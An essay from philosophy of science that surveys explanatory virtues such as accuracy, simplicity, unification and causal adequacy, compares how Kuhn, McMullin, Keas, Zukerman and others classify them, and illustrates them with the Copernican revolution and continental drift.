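# Explanatory virtues: how philosophers and psychologists classify the criteria for choosing between theories

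## Choosing between theories that fit the same data

Explanatory virtues are features of a theory or explanation that count in favour of choosing it over a rival, such as accuracy, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. Philosophers of science also call them theoretical virtues, or epistemic or cognitive values. They study these virtues because scientists often have to choose between theories before observation has settled the matter. Psychologists study them too, because people with no scientific training also find some explanations better than others.

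In this literature, a theory is a connected set of claims about how some part of the world works, usually including claims about things that nobody can observe directly. An explanation is an account of why a fact holds or an event happened, and philosophers call that fact or event the explanandum. Cabrera gives an example in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. A man leaves six bottles of beer in the refrigerator in the morning and finds five that night, with nothing else in the house disturbed. The missing bottle is the explanandum. His wife, the only other person who lives there, may have drunk it, or thirsty aliens may have broken in. The man immediately believes the first explanation. Both explanations fit the observation, so that fit cannot be his reason for preferring the first.

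### Underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. Curve-fitting is a simple example. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, so the points alone never determine one equation.

Some ties between theories are temporary. Newton's particle theory of light and Huygens's wave theory could both explain refraction, but experiments in the nineteenth century distinguished between them. Other ties seem permanent. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, cites a pair of theories that Newton noticed. The centre of the universe is at rest in one and moves at a constant velocity in the other, and the relative motions of bodies are the same in both.

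Defenders of a theory can also prolong a temporary tie by changing other assumptions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, background conditions and other theories. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in any of these assumptions. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Leverrier and Adams kept the laws and changed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets, and in 1846 Galle found Neptune. In 1859 Leverrier tried the same repair on Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, by positing a small inner planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit without it. Tulodziecki counts the choice between Newton's theory with Vulcan and Einstein's without it as underdetermined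 until Eddington measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919.

Philosophers who doubt that science gives knowledge of unobservable things have argued that every theory has an incompatible rival with exactly the same observable consequences, and that only those consequences bear on which theory to believe. If both premises are true, the evidence gives us no reason to believe any theory about the unobservable.

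The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. Serious scientific rivals are scarce, as Tulodziecki points out. A rival can always be constructed by supposing, for example, that the world behaves differently whenever nobody is looking, but such rivals count as much against everyday knowledge as against physics. Explanatory virtues challenge the second premise. If simplicity or causal plausibility also bears on belief, theories can fit the data equally well without being equally credible. The main dispute about these virtues is whether they indicate truth or only make a theory easier to use.

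### Inference to the best explanation

In an inference to the best explanation, we accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. Gilbert Harman named this pattern in 1965, and Cabrera, following William Lycan, sets it out in four steps: certain facts need explaining; a hypothesis explains them; no available competitor explains them as well; therefore the hypothesis is true, or, in more cautious versions, probably true. Darwin argued this way at the end of *On the Origin of Species*. He pointed to the shared bone structure of the human hand, the bat's wing and the porpoise's fin, and to the useless teeth of embryonic calves, and wrote that he could not believe a false theory would explain so much.

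Inference to the best explanation therefore depends on what makes one explanation better than another. Harman suggested that one hypothesis might be simpler than another, more plausible, less ad hoc, or able to explain more (an ad hoc hypothesis is added only to rescue a theory from one isolated problem). Much of the later literature on virtues grew out of this brief remark. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, notes that Harman gave it two sentences, defined none of the terms, and was mainly trying to show that ordinary generalization from observed cases is a special case of explanatory inference.

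Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguished two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would, if true, give the most understanding. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly correct but explains next to nothing, so it is likely without being lovely. Lipton argued that inference to the best explanation should concern loveliness. Scientists do infer the hypothesis they judge likeliest, but saying so leaves out how they reach that judgement, which a theory of inference should explain. He proposed that they use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

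A defender of the proposal has to identify the virtues that make an explanation lovely, show that lovely explanations are also the ones scientists judge likely, and show that loveliness guides that judgement. The last step is difficult. Precise predictions are an explanatory virtue, for example, but a critic can say that they support a theory merely because they were improbable beforehand, so that scientists are guided by probability rather than loveliness.

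Lipton also corrected the slogan "inference to the best explanation." Scientists sometimes accept none of the available explanations, and sometimes accept several compatible ones, such as opium's dormative power and a molecular account of its effects. He therefore defends inference to the best of the available competing explanations, provided that the best is good enough.

That proviso does not fully answer Bas van Fraassen's objection, known as the argument from the bad lot. The best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot, because the true one may not have occurred to anybody. Defenders of explanatory inference reply that background knowledge lets us rule out hopeless candidates before we compare the rest. Cabrera accepts this reply but gives a case in which background knowledge led scientists to reject a good hypothesis. For about twenty years after 1905, most physicists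 rejected Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in particles, because they took it as background knowledge that light was a wave. Cabrera answers that every method of reasoning beyond the data relies on background beliefs and can fail when they are wrong. This is fair, but it defends explanatory inference only by showing that its competitors share this weakness.

### Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe

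The standard example comes from astronomy, where three systems competed around 1600. In Ptolemy's, from the second century, the Earth rests at the centre, and each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle. In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, with the Earth and the other planets moving round it. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed a compromise in which the Sun and Moon circle a stationary Earth while the planets circle the Sun. According to Kuhn's *The Copernican Revolution*, the mathematical harmonies of Copernicus's system helped to turn Tycho against Ptolemy's, but for Tycho they did not outweigh the difficulties of a moving Earth.

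Miyake, in *Underdetermination and Decomposition in Kepler's Astronomia Nova*, explains that the observed paths of the planets across the sky were consistent with the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calculated where the planets stood in the sixteenth century and compared the results with the printed tables of the time. He found that accuracy was not a good reason to choose Copernicus over Ptolemy. Johannes Stoeffler's tables, based on Ptolemy's system, sometimes misplaced Mars by as much as 5°, about ten times the width of the full Moon. Tables that used Copernicus's figures were still wrong about Mars by nearly 5° in 1625.

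Telescope observations then ruled out one competitor. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so its lit side faces mostly away from us. Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* explains that an observer would see a slender sickle at best. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus pass through a complete set of phases, small when full and much larger when a thin crescent. That makes sense if Venus goes round the Sun and is beyond it when full and on our side of it when a crescent. But Venus also goes round the Sun in Tycho's system. The University of Oxford's *The phases of Venus, 1610-23* describes the observation as devastating for Ptolemy but says it did not disprove Tycho.

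In probabilistic terms, the prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior is its probability once the evidence is in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. This differs from Lipton's "likeliness", which concerns how probable the hypothesis itself is. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products to add up to one gives the posteriors. In an example with invented figures, an astronomer in 1609 gives Ptolemy a probability of 0.50, Tycho 0.30 and Copernicus 0.20, and treats these as the only options. The astronomer then sees a full Venus, which has a probability of 1 under Tycho's and Copernicus's systems and 0.02 under Ptolemy's, to allow for a faulty telescope.

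| System | Prior | Likelihood of a full Venus | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tycho | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Copernicus | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The probability of Ptolemy's theory falls sharply. Tycho's and Copernicus's theories both become more probable, but the odds between them stay at three to two because the evidence is equally probable on both. No observation of that kind could change those odds, so an astronomer needed some other reason to prefer one of them.

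Popular histories give simplicity as the reason for preferring Copernicus to Ptolemy, usually with the story, which Gingerich calls a myth, that Copernicus replaced eighty circles with thirty-four. Gingerich recomputed the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables, the standard source for predictions, and found plain Ptolemaic theory with a single epicycle for each outer planet. Counting only the circles that carry the Sun, Moon and planets along the zodiac, he gets 15 for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus. Copernicus kept epicycles because he insisted on uniform circular motion and so rejected the equant, Ptolemy's device of an off-centre point from which a planet's motion looks steady. A letter in Physics Today, *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, claims that with equants his system would have needed fewer epicycles than Ptolemy's.

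In another sense Copernicus did simplify. Ptolemy could enlarge or shrink one planet's circles without changing any other's, so his theory left the relative sizes of the orbits open. In Copernicus's system, the large epicycles of the outer planets all reflect the Earth's own orbit, so the size of every other orbit is fixed in proportion to it. Copernicus compared the older astronomy to a figure assembled from well-drawn limbs that belonged to different bodies. The dispute over simplicity was therefore partly about whether to count circles or independent assumptions. The common scale did not favor Copernicus over Tycho, however, because Tycho's arrangement preserves the same proportions.

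Johannes Kepler, Tycho's successor as Imperial Mathematician in Prague, disagreed with his opponent Ursus, who held that an astronomical hypothesis is a fiction for calculating positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*, he answered that false hypotheses yield true predictions only by luck, and that physical causes could decide between systems whose predictions agree. The title of his 1609 book announced a new astronomy "Based upon Causes". In it, a power issues from the Sun and weakens with distance, so a planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. This gave Kepler a physical reason to put the Sun in the middle.

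Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, takes the episode as proof that accuracy cannot be the only criterion, because accuracy alone did not give astronomers at the time sufficient reason to put the Sun at the centre. That seems right, with two qualifications. First, Kepler's theory was also more accurate than its predecessors. He gave up circular orbits because his best circular model differed from Tycho's observations by eight minutes of arc (about an eighth of a degree), although a Tychonic system with ellipses could have matched his theory position for position. Second, the cause Kepler favoured, a kind of magnetism, was wrong. The demand for a plausible cause led him to the right arrangement through a false mechanism, while Tycho, who also cared about physical plausibility, had concluded from the physics he knew that the Earth stands still.

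### Lists and classifications

Gingerich describes the common scale of the Copernican orbits as both a striking unification and a profound simplification. A bare list of virtues doesn't show whether these are two merits or one merit under two names. Most accounts of the virtues have been lists of this sort, including Harman's, the five criteria of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and Lipton's scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity.

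Keas sorts the virtues into four groups: evidential virtues, which concern how well a theory accounts for the facts; coherential virtues, which concern how well its parts fit with each other and with other beliefs; aesthetic virtues; and diachronic virtues, which a theory can show only after it has been in use for some time. Within each group, he defines each virtue by contrast with similar ones. A simple theory explains the same facts as its rivals with less theoretical content, and a unifying theory explains more kinds of fact with the same amount. By these definitions, Copernicus's theory is both simpler and more unifying than Ptolemy's. It needs fewer independent sizes to account for the same planetary positions, and the assumption that makes the extra sizes unnecessary also yields the order and relative distances of the planets, which Ptolemy's theory left open.

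Classifying the virtues also reveals duplicates and gaps. Tulodziecki's illustrative list includes unifying power, scope and consilience (explaining facts from separate domains) as separate items. Keas treats broad scope as another name for unification, and consilience as unification that a theory achieves later in its development. If he is right, anyone who credits a theory with all three is counting one strength three times. Keas also says that his scheme led him to notice applicability, a theory's record of guiding practical action, which earlier lists had left out. Ernan McMullin's older classification put fit with the evidence in a group by itself, but Keas adds causal adequacy and explanatory depth to that group, which gives Kepler's criterion a place of its own. These virtues build on one another, since a theory usually has to fit the facts before it can identify their plausible causes,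 and has to identify those causes before it can trace them further back.

Philosophers disagree about how to group the virtues, and the grouping can affect which virtues count in choosing a theory. McMullin dismissed aesthetic virtues as irrelevant to rational choice and classed consilience as a diachronic virtue. Keas classes unification mainly as an aesthetic virtue. Someone who accepted both McMullin's view of aesthetic virtues and Keas's classification of unification would have to disregard unification, the feature Copernicus prized most in his own system.

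## The main lists of virtues and how each is organized

### Lists without classes

The usual starting point is the five criteria in Kuhn's 1977 paper *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn had written that no proof can settle a choice between theories. Critics took him to mean that scientists have no good reasons for choosing, which would make the choice a matter of "mob psychology". He replied that scientists do share reasons. A theory should be accurate, agreeing with existing observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, with consequences that extend far beyond the facts it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. It should also be fruitful, leading to new findings.

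Kuhn did not mean the five to be exhaustive, and he did not sort them. A remark that Keas quotes helps to explain why. Kuhn thought that values of this kind are, roughly speaking, permanent features of science, provided that the list stays short and the specifications stay vague. Because the specifications are vague, one word can cover two demands. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems were both internally consistent, but only Ptolemy's was consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly. Kuhn's "simplicity" also covers two demands. He defines it as order among otherwise isolated phenomena, which is close to what later authors call unification, but his example, one circle per planet in Copernicus against two in Ptolemy, concerns economy.

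W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian give a different list in *The Web of Belief* (1978). Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, records five virtues from it: conservatism, modesty, simplicity, generality and refutability. Conservatism means conflicting with as few earlier beliefs as possible, and generality is what Kuhn calls scope. A hypothesis is refutable if some imaginable event would refute it. A hypothesis is more modest than a rival if the rival implies it but not the other way round. For the missing beer, "his wife drank it" is more modest than "his wife drank it to annoy him".

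Paul Thagard's *The Best Explanation: Criteria for Theory Choice*, also from 1978, has only three criteria, which are consilience, simplicity and analogy (da Silva, 2017, *Paul Thagard e a inferência da melhor explicação*). Thagard requires a consilient theory to explain facts from more than one domain. In his main example, quoted by Sardi (2024) in *Inferência da melhor explicação, virtudes explicativas e critérios para a escolha*, Newton's mechanics explained the motions of planets, comets and tides, and general relativity was more consilient because it also explained Mercury's orbit, the bending of light and the reddening of light in strong gravity. Analogy favours an explanation whose mechanism resembles a familiar and well-established one. Accuracy is missing from both Thagard's list and the five criteria that Zukerman records for Quine and Ullian, probably because both lists concern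 hypotheses that already account for the observations.

The seven criteria that Zukerman takes from W. H. Newton-Smith's *The Rationality of Science* (1981) depend much more on a theory's history. Observational nesting means that a theory preserves the observational successes of its predecessors. Track record is what the theory has achieved so far, fertility is what it may still lead to, and smoothness is how easily its defenders can adjust it after a failure. The other three are internal consistency, support from neighbouring theories, and compatibility with well-grounded metaphysical beliefs.

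Philosophers still write unsorted lists. Nyrup, in *Samuel Schindler, Theoretical Virtues in Science*, reports that Schindler's 2018 book includes accuracy, simplicity, unification, coherence and fertility among the virtues of good theories. Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, lists eleven virtues, partly by splitting items that others merge. He separates empirical fit from accuracy, because two theories may both fit the data although one fits more tightly. He also separates scope, the size of the domain a theory covers, from unification, which brings together facts that had seemed independent.

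Mohammadian finds that the published lists of virtues overlap considerably and have changed little over the centuries. Almost every item appears in Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century notes on good and excellent hypotheses. This continuity suggests that the lists record real habits of scientific judgement. It is weaker evidence that their authors agree in detail, since people can easily agree on vague items.

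### McMullin's and Keas's classes

According to Keas, Ernan McMullin proposed the first real taxonomy of the virtues in 1996 and gave its final version in 2014. McMullin set empirical fit apart because a theory must first account for the data already in hand. He sorted the remaining virtues, which complement that fit, by what one examines to assess them. One assesses the internal virtues (consistency and coherence) by comparing the theory's parts with each other, and the contextual virtues by comparing the theory with related knowledge and deeper metaphysical commitments. The diachronic virtues (durability, fertility and consilience) depend on the theory's record since it first appeared. McMullin left simplicity out as too problematic.

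Keas borrows from this scheme and extends it to twelve virtues, three in each class:

- evidential: evidential accuracy, causal adequacy, explanatory depth
- coherential: internal consistency, internal coherence (the absence of ad hoc hypotheses), universal coherence (fit with other warranted beliefs)
- aesthetic: beauty, simplicity, unification
- diachronic: durability (having survived tests), fruitfulness, applicability

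He reached this arrangement by collecting virtues from the literature, trying several groupings, and comparing the result with earlier schemes. He orders the first three classes by the weight philosophers usually give them, from the evidential virtues down to the aesthetic virtues, which may have no bearing on truth.

The diachronic class stands outside this ranking because it groups virtues by when a theory can have them, while the other classes group them by what they concern. The same success can therefore qualify for two classes. If astronomers make an observation fifty years after a theory is published and the theory accommodates it, the theory fits the evidence, but Keas counts the success towards durability.

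Keas classifies unification by when it occurs. If a theory unifies separate kinds of fact from the start, he counts this as an aesthetic virtue. If it does so later, by extending to a new domain in a surprising way, he counts this as fruitfulness and gives it more weight. Early unification may reflect the theorist's taste or skill in accommodating known facts, and it is harder to attribute a later surprise to either. That is a good reason to weigh the two cases differently, but a weaker reason to call the first one aesthetic, since skill at accommodation can inflate a theory's accuracy too.

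Keas's main argument for classing unification as an aesthetic virtue is that, by his definitions, it is the counterpart of simplicity, the aesthetic virtue philosophers cite most often. He therefore finds it plausible that the two belong in the same class. But someone who thinks unification concerns how much of the world a theory explains could use the same connection to argue that simplicity is not an aesthetic virtue either.

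### Progressive expansion

Keas also claims that every class has the same internal order, a "repeating pattern of progressive disclosure and expansion", in which each virtue goes further than the one before. He takes this as a sign that the virtues work together and accumulate as a theory matures.

The evidential class supports Keas best, because each of its virtues usually depends on the one before it. In the coherential class, the comparison widens from logical relations among a theory's parts, to their fit as a plausible whole, to their fit with everything else we have reason to believe. But the later virtues do not depend on the earlier ones in the same way. Adding Leverrier's planet Vulcan to Newtonian astronomy was arguably ad hoc, which would lower the theory's internal coherence, yet in 1859 the planet agreed well with what astronomers already believed. The diachronic class also widens,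 from surviving tests, to prompting discoveries, to guiding practical action, but a theory can skip a step here too. Engineers can use a well-tested theory that has led to no further discoveries, and Keas observes that theories about the history of the Earth or of life, however successful, seldom have technological uses.

In the aesthetic class, by contrast, Keas starts with the most general virtue, beauty, and calls simplicity and unification special cases of it. A theory may be beautiful because it is symmetrical without being simpler than its rivals, so simplicity is narrower than beauty. Unification does not build on simplicity either. Keas describes the two as complementary, since simplicity concerns the theory's content and unification concerns its relation to the facts. There is therefore some sense of expansion from simplicity to unification, but none from beauty to simplicity.

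The classes therefore have less in common than Keas suggests. The evidential virtues mostly depend on one another, the coherential and diachronic virtues widen in range, and the aesthetic virtues go from general to particular. The pattern thus gives little support to his argument for a coordinated system, although the classes don't depend on it. Keas recommends the rest of the scheme to readers who reject the aesthetic class.

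### Coverage as a fifth class

Zukerman, a computer scientist, keeps Keas's four classes and adds a fifth, coverage, for virtues that concern how far a theory applies beyond the observations that prompted it. Coverage consists of completeness, scope, consilience, unification and importance (explaining the more salient phenomena). Zukerman drops Keas's beauty and applicability and adds twelve virtues from other authors, for a total of twenty-two. Because beauty is dropped and unification moves to coverage, the aesthetic class contains only simplicity and modesty, and Zukerman redefines the class in terms of brevity.

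Keas reports that the unsystematic lists in a 2013 survey by Martin Carrier contain no major virtue beyond Keas's own twelve. Several of Zukerman's additions could also fit into Keas's classes. Analogy with familiar mechanisms is a kind of fit with other beliefs, and refutability is close to testability, which Keas treats as a prerequisite of durability. Modesty overlaps with simplicity, since a hypothesis that claims less has less content. Importance, however, has no obvious place among the twelve. Optimality, which Zukerman takes from McMullin and defines as affording the best explanation available, is a doubtful virtue because the other virtues are supposed to help us decide which available explanation is best.

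Unification fits more naturally under coverage than under beauty, but the coverage class is less uniform than Zukerman's description suggests. A theory is more complete than a rival if it explains more observations, even if it was built to explain all of them. Under Zukerman's definitions, only scope requires a theory to go beyond the observations it was built for. Zukerman also orders part of the class by logical strength, holding that consilience entails unification and unification entails completeness. The first entailment does not follow from Zukerman's definitions, because a theory could explain facts in two domains by using twice as many principles as its rival, which would make it consilient but not unifying.

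The scheme is meant to identify which virtues apply to explanations of machine-learning models, such as an account of why a model rated a particular car acceptable. Zukerman sets aside the diachronic class, which at most applies to the procedure that generates the explanations. Zukerman also excludes causal adequacy, arguing that the explanation does not cause the model or its output. That seems mistaken, because causal adequacy concerns whether the factors cited in an explanation produce the effect, and the car's four doors and large boot may well have produced the rating.

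Sardi's classification, also from 2024, has six categories: consistency, unification, fertility, testability with empirical adequacy, conservatism, and coherence with earlier knowledge. He organizes them around Lipton's account of inference, in which scientists first narrow the field to serious candidates and then choose among them. Consistency applies in the first stage, and the other virtues matter mainly in the second. Scientists judge all the virtues against earlier knowledge.

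Sardi includes scope, consilience and simplicity under unification. Like Keas, he keeps simplicity and unification together, but not because both are beautiful. Two of his other choices are less convincing. He puts testability and empirical adequacy under one heading, although a theory can be easy to test and fail every test. He gives conservatism and coherence with earlier knowledge separate headings, because he considers conservatism a general policy of science and coherence a measure of single hypotheses. Both are criteria of agreement with accepted knowledge, so a scientist who scored a theory on each would risk counting the same merit twice.

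The table shows where the authors place four of the most disputed virtues.

| Author | Simplicity | Unification | Fruitfulness | Fit with other beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | separate item | mostly under scope | separate item | part of consistency |
| Quine and Ullian | separate item | generality | not listed | conservatism |
| Thagard (1978) | separate item | consilience | not listed | analogy, in part |
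| Newton-Smith | not in Zukerman's summary | not in Zukerman's summary | fertility | support from other theories; compatibility with metaphysical beliefs |
| McMullin | excluded | diachronic, as consilience | diachronic | contextual |
| Keas | aesthetic | aesthetic; diachronic if it comes later | diachronic | coherential |
| Zukerman | aesthetic | coverage | diachronic | coherential |
| Sardi | part of unification | separate heading | separate heading | two headings |

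Fruitfulness is the easiest virtue to classify. Authors who name their classes all call it diachronic, and it doesn't obviously fit any other class. Authors differ most on where to place simplicity and unification, whose connection with truth is also the hardest to establish. An author who doubts that connection has a reason to put them in a class of their own or, as McMullin does with simplicity, to leave them out.

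### One word, several virtues

Even the general term is in dispute. Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling the criteria virtues or values because the words suggest that people choose them freely. Two people can legitimately hold opposite values, but if they contradict each other about a fact, at least one is wrong. Mohammadian keeps the usual words only because they are common.

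The names of individual virtues cause more practical difficulty. Besides the authors already mentioned, Zukerman compares how several others use these names: Matthew van Cleave in a logic textbook (2016), Stathis Psillos (2002) and Adolfas Mackonis (2013) in work on inference to the best explanation, Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward (2003) in an analysis of explanatory depth, and Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger (2011) in a proposed measure of explanatory power. The table lists the conflicting uses most likely to mislead.

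| Word | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Hitchcock and Woodward: answering more questions about how the same system would behave if things were different | van Cleave: not raising more questions than the explanation answers |
| Unification | Keas: explaining more kinds of fact with the same content | Lipton, as Zukerman reads him: what van Cleave calls depth |
| Modesty | Quine and Ullian: being logically weaker than a rival | van Cleave: making only claims that are relevant to the observed facts |
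| Consilience | Thagard: explaining facts from more than one domain | Psillos: fitting background knowledge |
| Explanatory power | Schupbach and Sprenger: making the explanandum less surprising | Mackonis: an overall merit that derives from unification, depth and simplicity |
| Coherence | McMullin, of internal coherence: having no ad hoc hypotheses | Mackonis: fitting background knowledge |

Some of these meanings conflict. Thagard cites the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, among the facts that make quantum mechanics consilient. Einstein explained that effect by proposing that light consists of particles, which contradicted the accepted wave theory. The same claim therefore made his hypothesis more consilient in Thagard's sense and less consilient in Psillos's. Different senses of depth can conflict in the same way. An explanation that introduces a new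 kind of entity may answer many more questions about how a system would behave under other conditions, but also raise new questions about the entity.

"Explanatory power" has more meanings than the table shows. Keas notes that Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski (2010) divide it into five components, among them precision and ease of understanding, and that most authors use the term for causal adequacy and depth. Mohammadian uses it for a theory's ability to explain a phenomenon by causes, mechanisms or laws. Zukerman puts Schupbach and Sprenger's version under "conservativeness", together with van Cleave's demand that an explanation require us to give up few established beliefs. These demands differ, because a conspiracy theory can meet the first by making a strange event look entirely expected and fail the second by requiring us to abandon much of what we believed about the people involved.

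Authors can also use the same two terms but define them differently. For Keas, internal consistency means only that a theory's parts do not contradict each other, and whether they form a plausible whole is a matter of internal coherence. Zukerman adapts Keas's scheme but makes forming a plausible whole part of internal consistency, so internal coherence covers only the absence of ad hoc hypotheses.

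Readers disagree about what Lipton means by "unification". Sardi reads it as covering scope, consilience and simplicity. In the notes, Zukerman likens it to van Cleave's depth and distinguishes it from everyone else's unification, although the same paper also cites Lipton among the sources for the ordinary sense. Keas matches ordinary unification with what Lipton calls "variety", the support a theory gets from evidence of different kinds. Zukerman cites the 1991 edition of Lipton's book for this virtue and Sardi cites the 2004 edition, which may explain part of the difference.

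## Evidential virtues: fit, causes and depth

### Accuracy

"Accuracy" is another word that covers two demands, which Mohammadian separates as empirical fit and accuracy proper. Suppose a stone takes 2.02 seconds to fall 20 metres. A theory that predicts a fall of between one and three seconds fits that measurement. A theory that predicts between 2.0 and 2.1 seconds also fits it, but is more accurate because its prediction is narrower. Narrowness matters because a theory can fit the data more easily when it rules out less, and a theory that allowed any time at all would fit every measurement.

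The better the data, the more accuracy can help us choose between theories. Kepler could reject circular orbits over a discrepancy of eight minutes of arc only because he trusted Tycho's observations to be that exact.

A perfect fit, on the other hand, can be a warning. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height h, in metres, from which an object drops to the time t, in seconds, that it takes to land: h = 4.9t². The 4.9 is half of 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of a falling object near the Earth's surface. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, show how to rig a rival to this law by adding a product that equals zero at every height of interest. If those heights are 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres, the rigged law is:

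h + (h − 4.9)(h − 19.6)(h − 44.1) = 4.9t²

At each of the three heights one bracket is zero, so the law gives the correct times of one, two and three seconds and fits those data as well as Galileo's law. For a drop of 10 metres, however, it gives about 18.5 seconds, when the true time is 1.4. For a drop of 30 metres t² is negative, so the law gives no time. Hitchcock and Woodward compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. They suggest that a generalization explains an outcome only if it also holds for all values close to the actual ones.

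Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every point reproduces the errors too (this is overfitting, which is relevant to the case for simplicity). A close fit is therefore weak evidence for a theory with enough adjustable parts to fit any data.

Philosophers commonly require a theory to agree roughly with the data before they consider its other virtues. Heather Douglas, whose 2013 classification Keas describes, separates minimal criteria from ideals and puts agreement with the evidence among the minimal criteria. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright object to this filter. They think most work on theory choice is misguided because even authors who no longer aim at truth begin by discarding theories that do not fit. Their objection is a good one when people need a theory for a limited job. For example, engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics, even though it fails at speeds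 near that of light. The objection is less persuasive when people are deciding which theory to believe.

### Causal adequacy

A theory can match the data closely without identifying what produces them. A harbour master can predict the next high tide from a long record of earlier ones without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. A theory has the further virtue that Keas calls causal adequacy if it names causes that could plausibly produce the effects.

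His main example is continental drift. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The outlines of continents on opposite sides of an ocean fit together, and their rocks and fossils match. But Wegener could not say what force had moved the continents. He called the question premature and thought geologists should first establish that the continents had moved, and how. For decades critics complained that the theory had no plausible mechanism.

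The evidence that changed geologists' minds concerned the movements, not the forces behind them. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed, which allowed geologists to work out where the continents had been. Studies of the sea floor showed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. This evidence won wide acceptance for the updated theory, plate tectonics, in the late 1960s, although its mechanism was still unsettled. Later evidence pointed to circulating currents in the hot, soft mantle beneath the plates, and geophysicists have since found other processes that help move the plates.

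The case shows that scientists do not always require causal adequacy before they accept a theory, but not that Wegener's critics were unreasonable to ask for it. When the evidence consisted of shapes, rocks and fossils, a geologist could still suspect coincidence, or suppose that animals had crossed on land that later sank. A known mechanism would have made moving continents easier to believe. Once several kinds of measurement agreed on the movements, a mechanism would have added less support. Kepler's demand for a physical cause had favoured the right arrangement of the planets, but here the same demand counted against a theory that was largely correct.

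Whether a theory is causally adequate also depends on which effect it is meant to explain. According to Keas, causal adequacy concerns an effect's immediate cause, and depth concerns the causes further back. By that standard, Wegener did give a cause for the matching fossils: the animals had lived on one continent that later split. He lacked a cause for the splitting. Newton similarly explained the tides by gravity but offered no cause for gravity. So Wegener's critics were complaining about a lack of depth, unless the effect to be explained was the movement of the continents.

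Some good explanations cite no causes. Keas mentions the path of a free particle, which physicists can explain by the geometry of spacetime, and he allows that such an explanation is "causally adequate" in a broad sense. Hitchcock and Woodward prefer to call explanations like this non-causal. Other explanations cite several causes. Helen Longino, whom Keas cites, argues that an adequate account must often include several interacting factors, and the forces on a plate seem to be an example.

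Scientists sometimes check a proposed cause by building many models of the same phenomenon, a method called robustness analysis. Michael Weisberg argues that if the models differ widely in their other assumptions but share one causal structure, and all of them produce the effect, the real phenomenon probably has that structure too. The method is less reliable when the models are too similar, since they may all produce the effect because of a mistaken assumption they share.

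### Refutability

Zukerman classes refutability, which comes from Quine and Ullian's list, as an evidential virtue. It fits oddly there because it concerns evidence that nobody has yet collected. The claim that stones fall upwards is very easy to refute, but that does not support it, since a theory gains support by passing tests that it could have failed.

Refutability therefore looks more like what Douglas calls a minimal condition. If a hypothesis is compatible with every possible observation, its agreement with the actual ones does not support it. Hypotheses can meet this condition to different degrees. The claim that some unseen matter orbits between Mercury and the Sun is compatible with almost any failed search. A claim that specified the size and orbit of a planet there would be easier to refute, and for the same reason a sighting in the right place would have supported it more strongly.

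Duhem's point about auxiliary assumptions makes the condition less strict than it sounds, because a defender can keep protecting any hypothesis by changing those assumptions.

Zukerman doubts that refutability applies to an explanation of a single output of a machine-learning model, arguing that no imaginable instance would refute it. But it seems possible to imagine one. If the explanation is that a model rated a car acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot, we can give the model a car that is identical except that it has two doors and a small boot. If the rating stays the same, that is evidence against the explanation.

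### Explanatory depth

In that test, we consider what would have happened if the car had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward base their account of depth on questions of this kind. For them, explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, and a generalization does this if we can use it to work out how the outcome would have changed had the relevant factors been different. One generalization is deeper than another if it gives correct answers to more of these what-if questions about the same system.

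Hitchcock and Woodward start with a formula that predicts a plant's height by multiplying the amounts of water and fertilizer it receives by constants and adding the results. The formula explains something, since a gardener can use it to estimate how much taller the plant would have grown with more water. But it breaks down easily. For example, a large quantity of water on the last day of the season will not make the plant shoot up. A theory of the physiology of growth would presumably hold in more such cases and would give a deeper explanation. The changes that matter here are what they call interventions, which affect the outcome only through the factor in question. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it is not an intervention on the amount of water, because the damage also affects the plant's height.

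Free fall shows the difference in numbers. In Galileo's law the acceleration is a constant, 9.81 m/s². Newton's law of gravitation, combined with his second law of motion, gives a formula for it:

g = GM / r²

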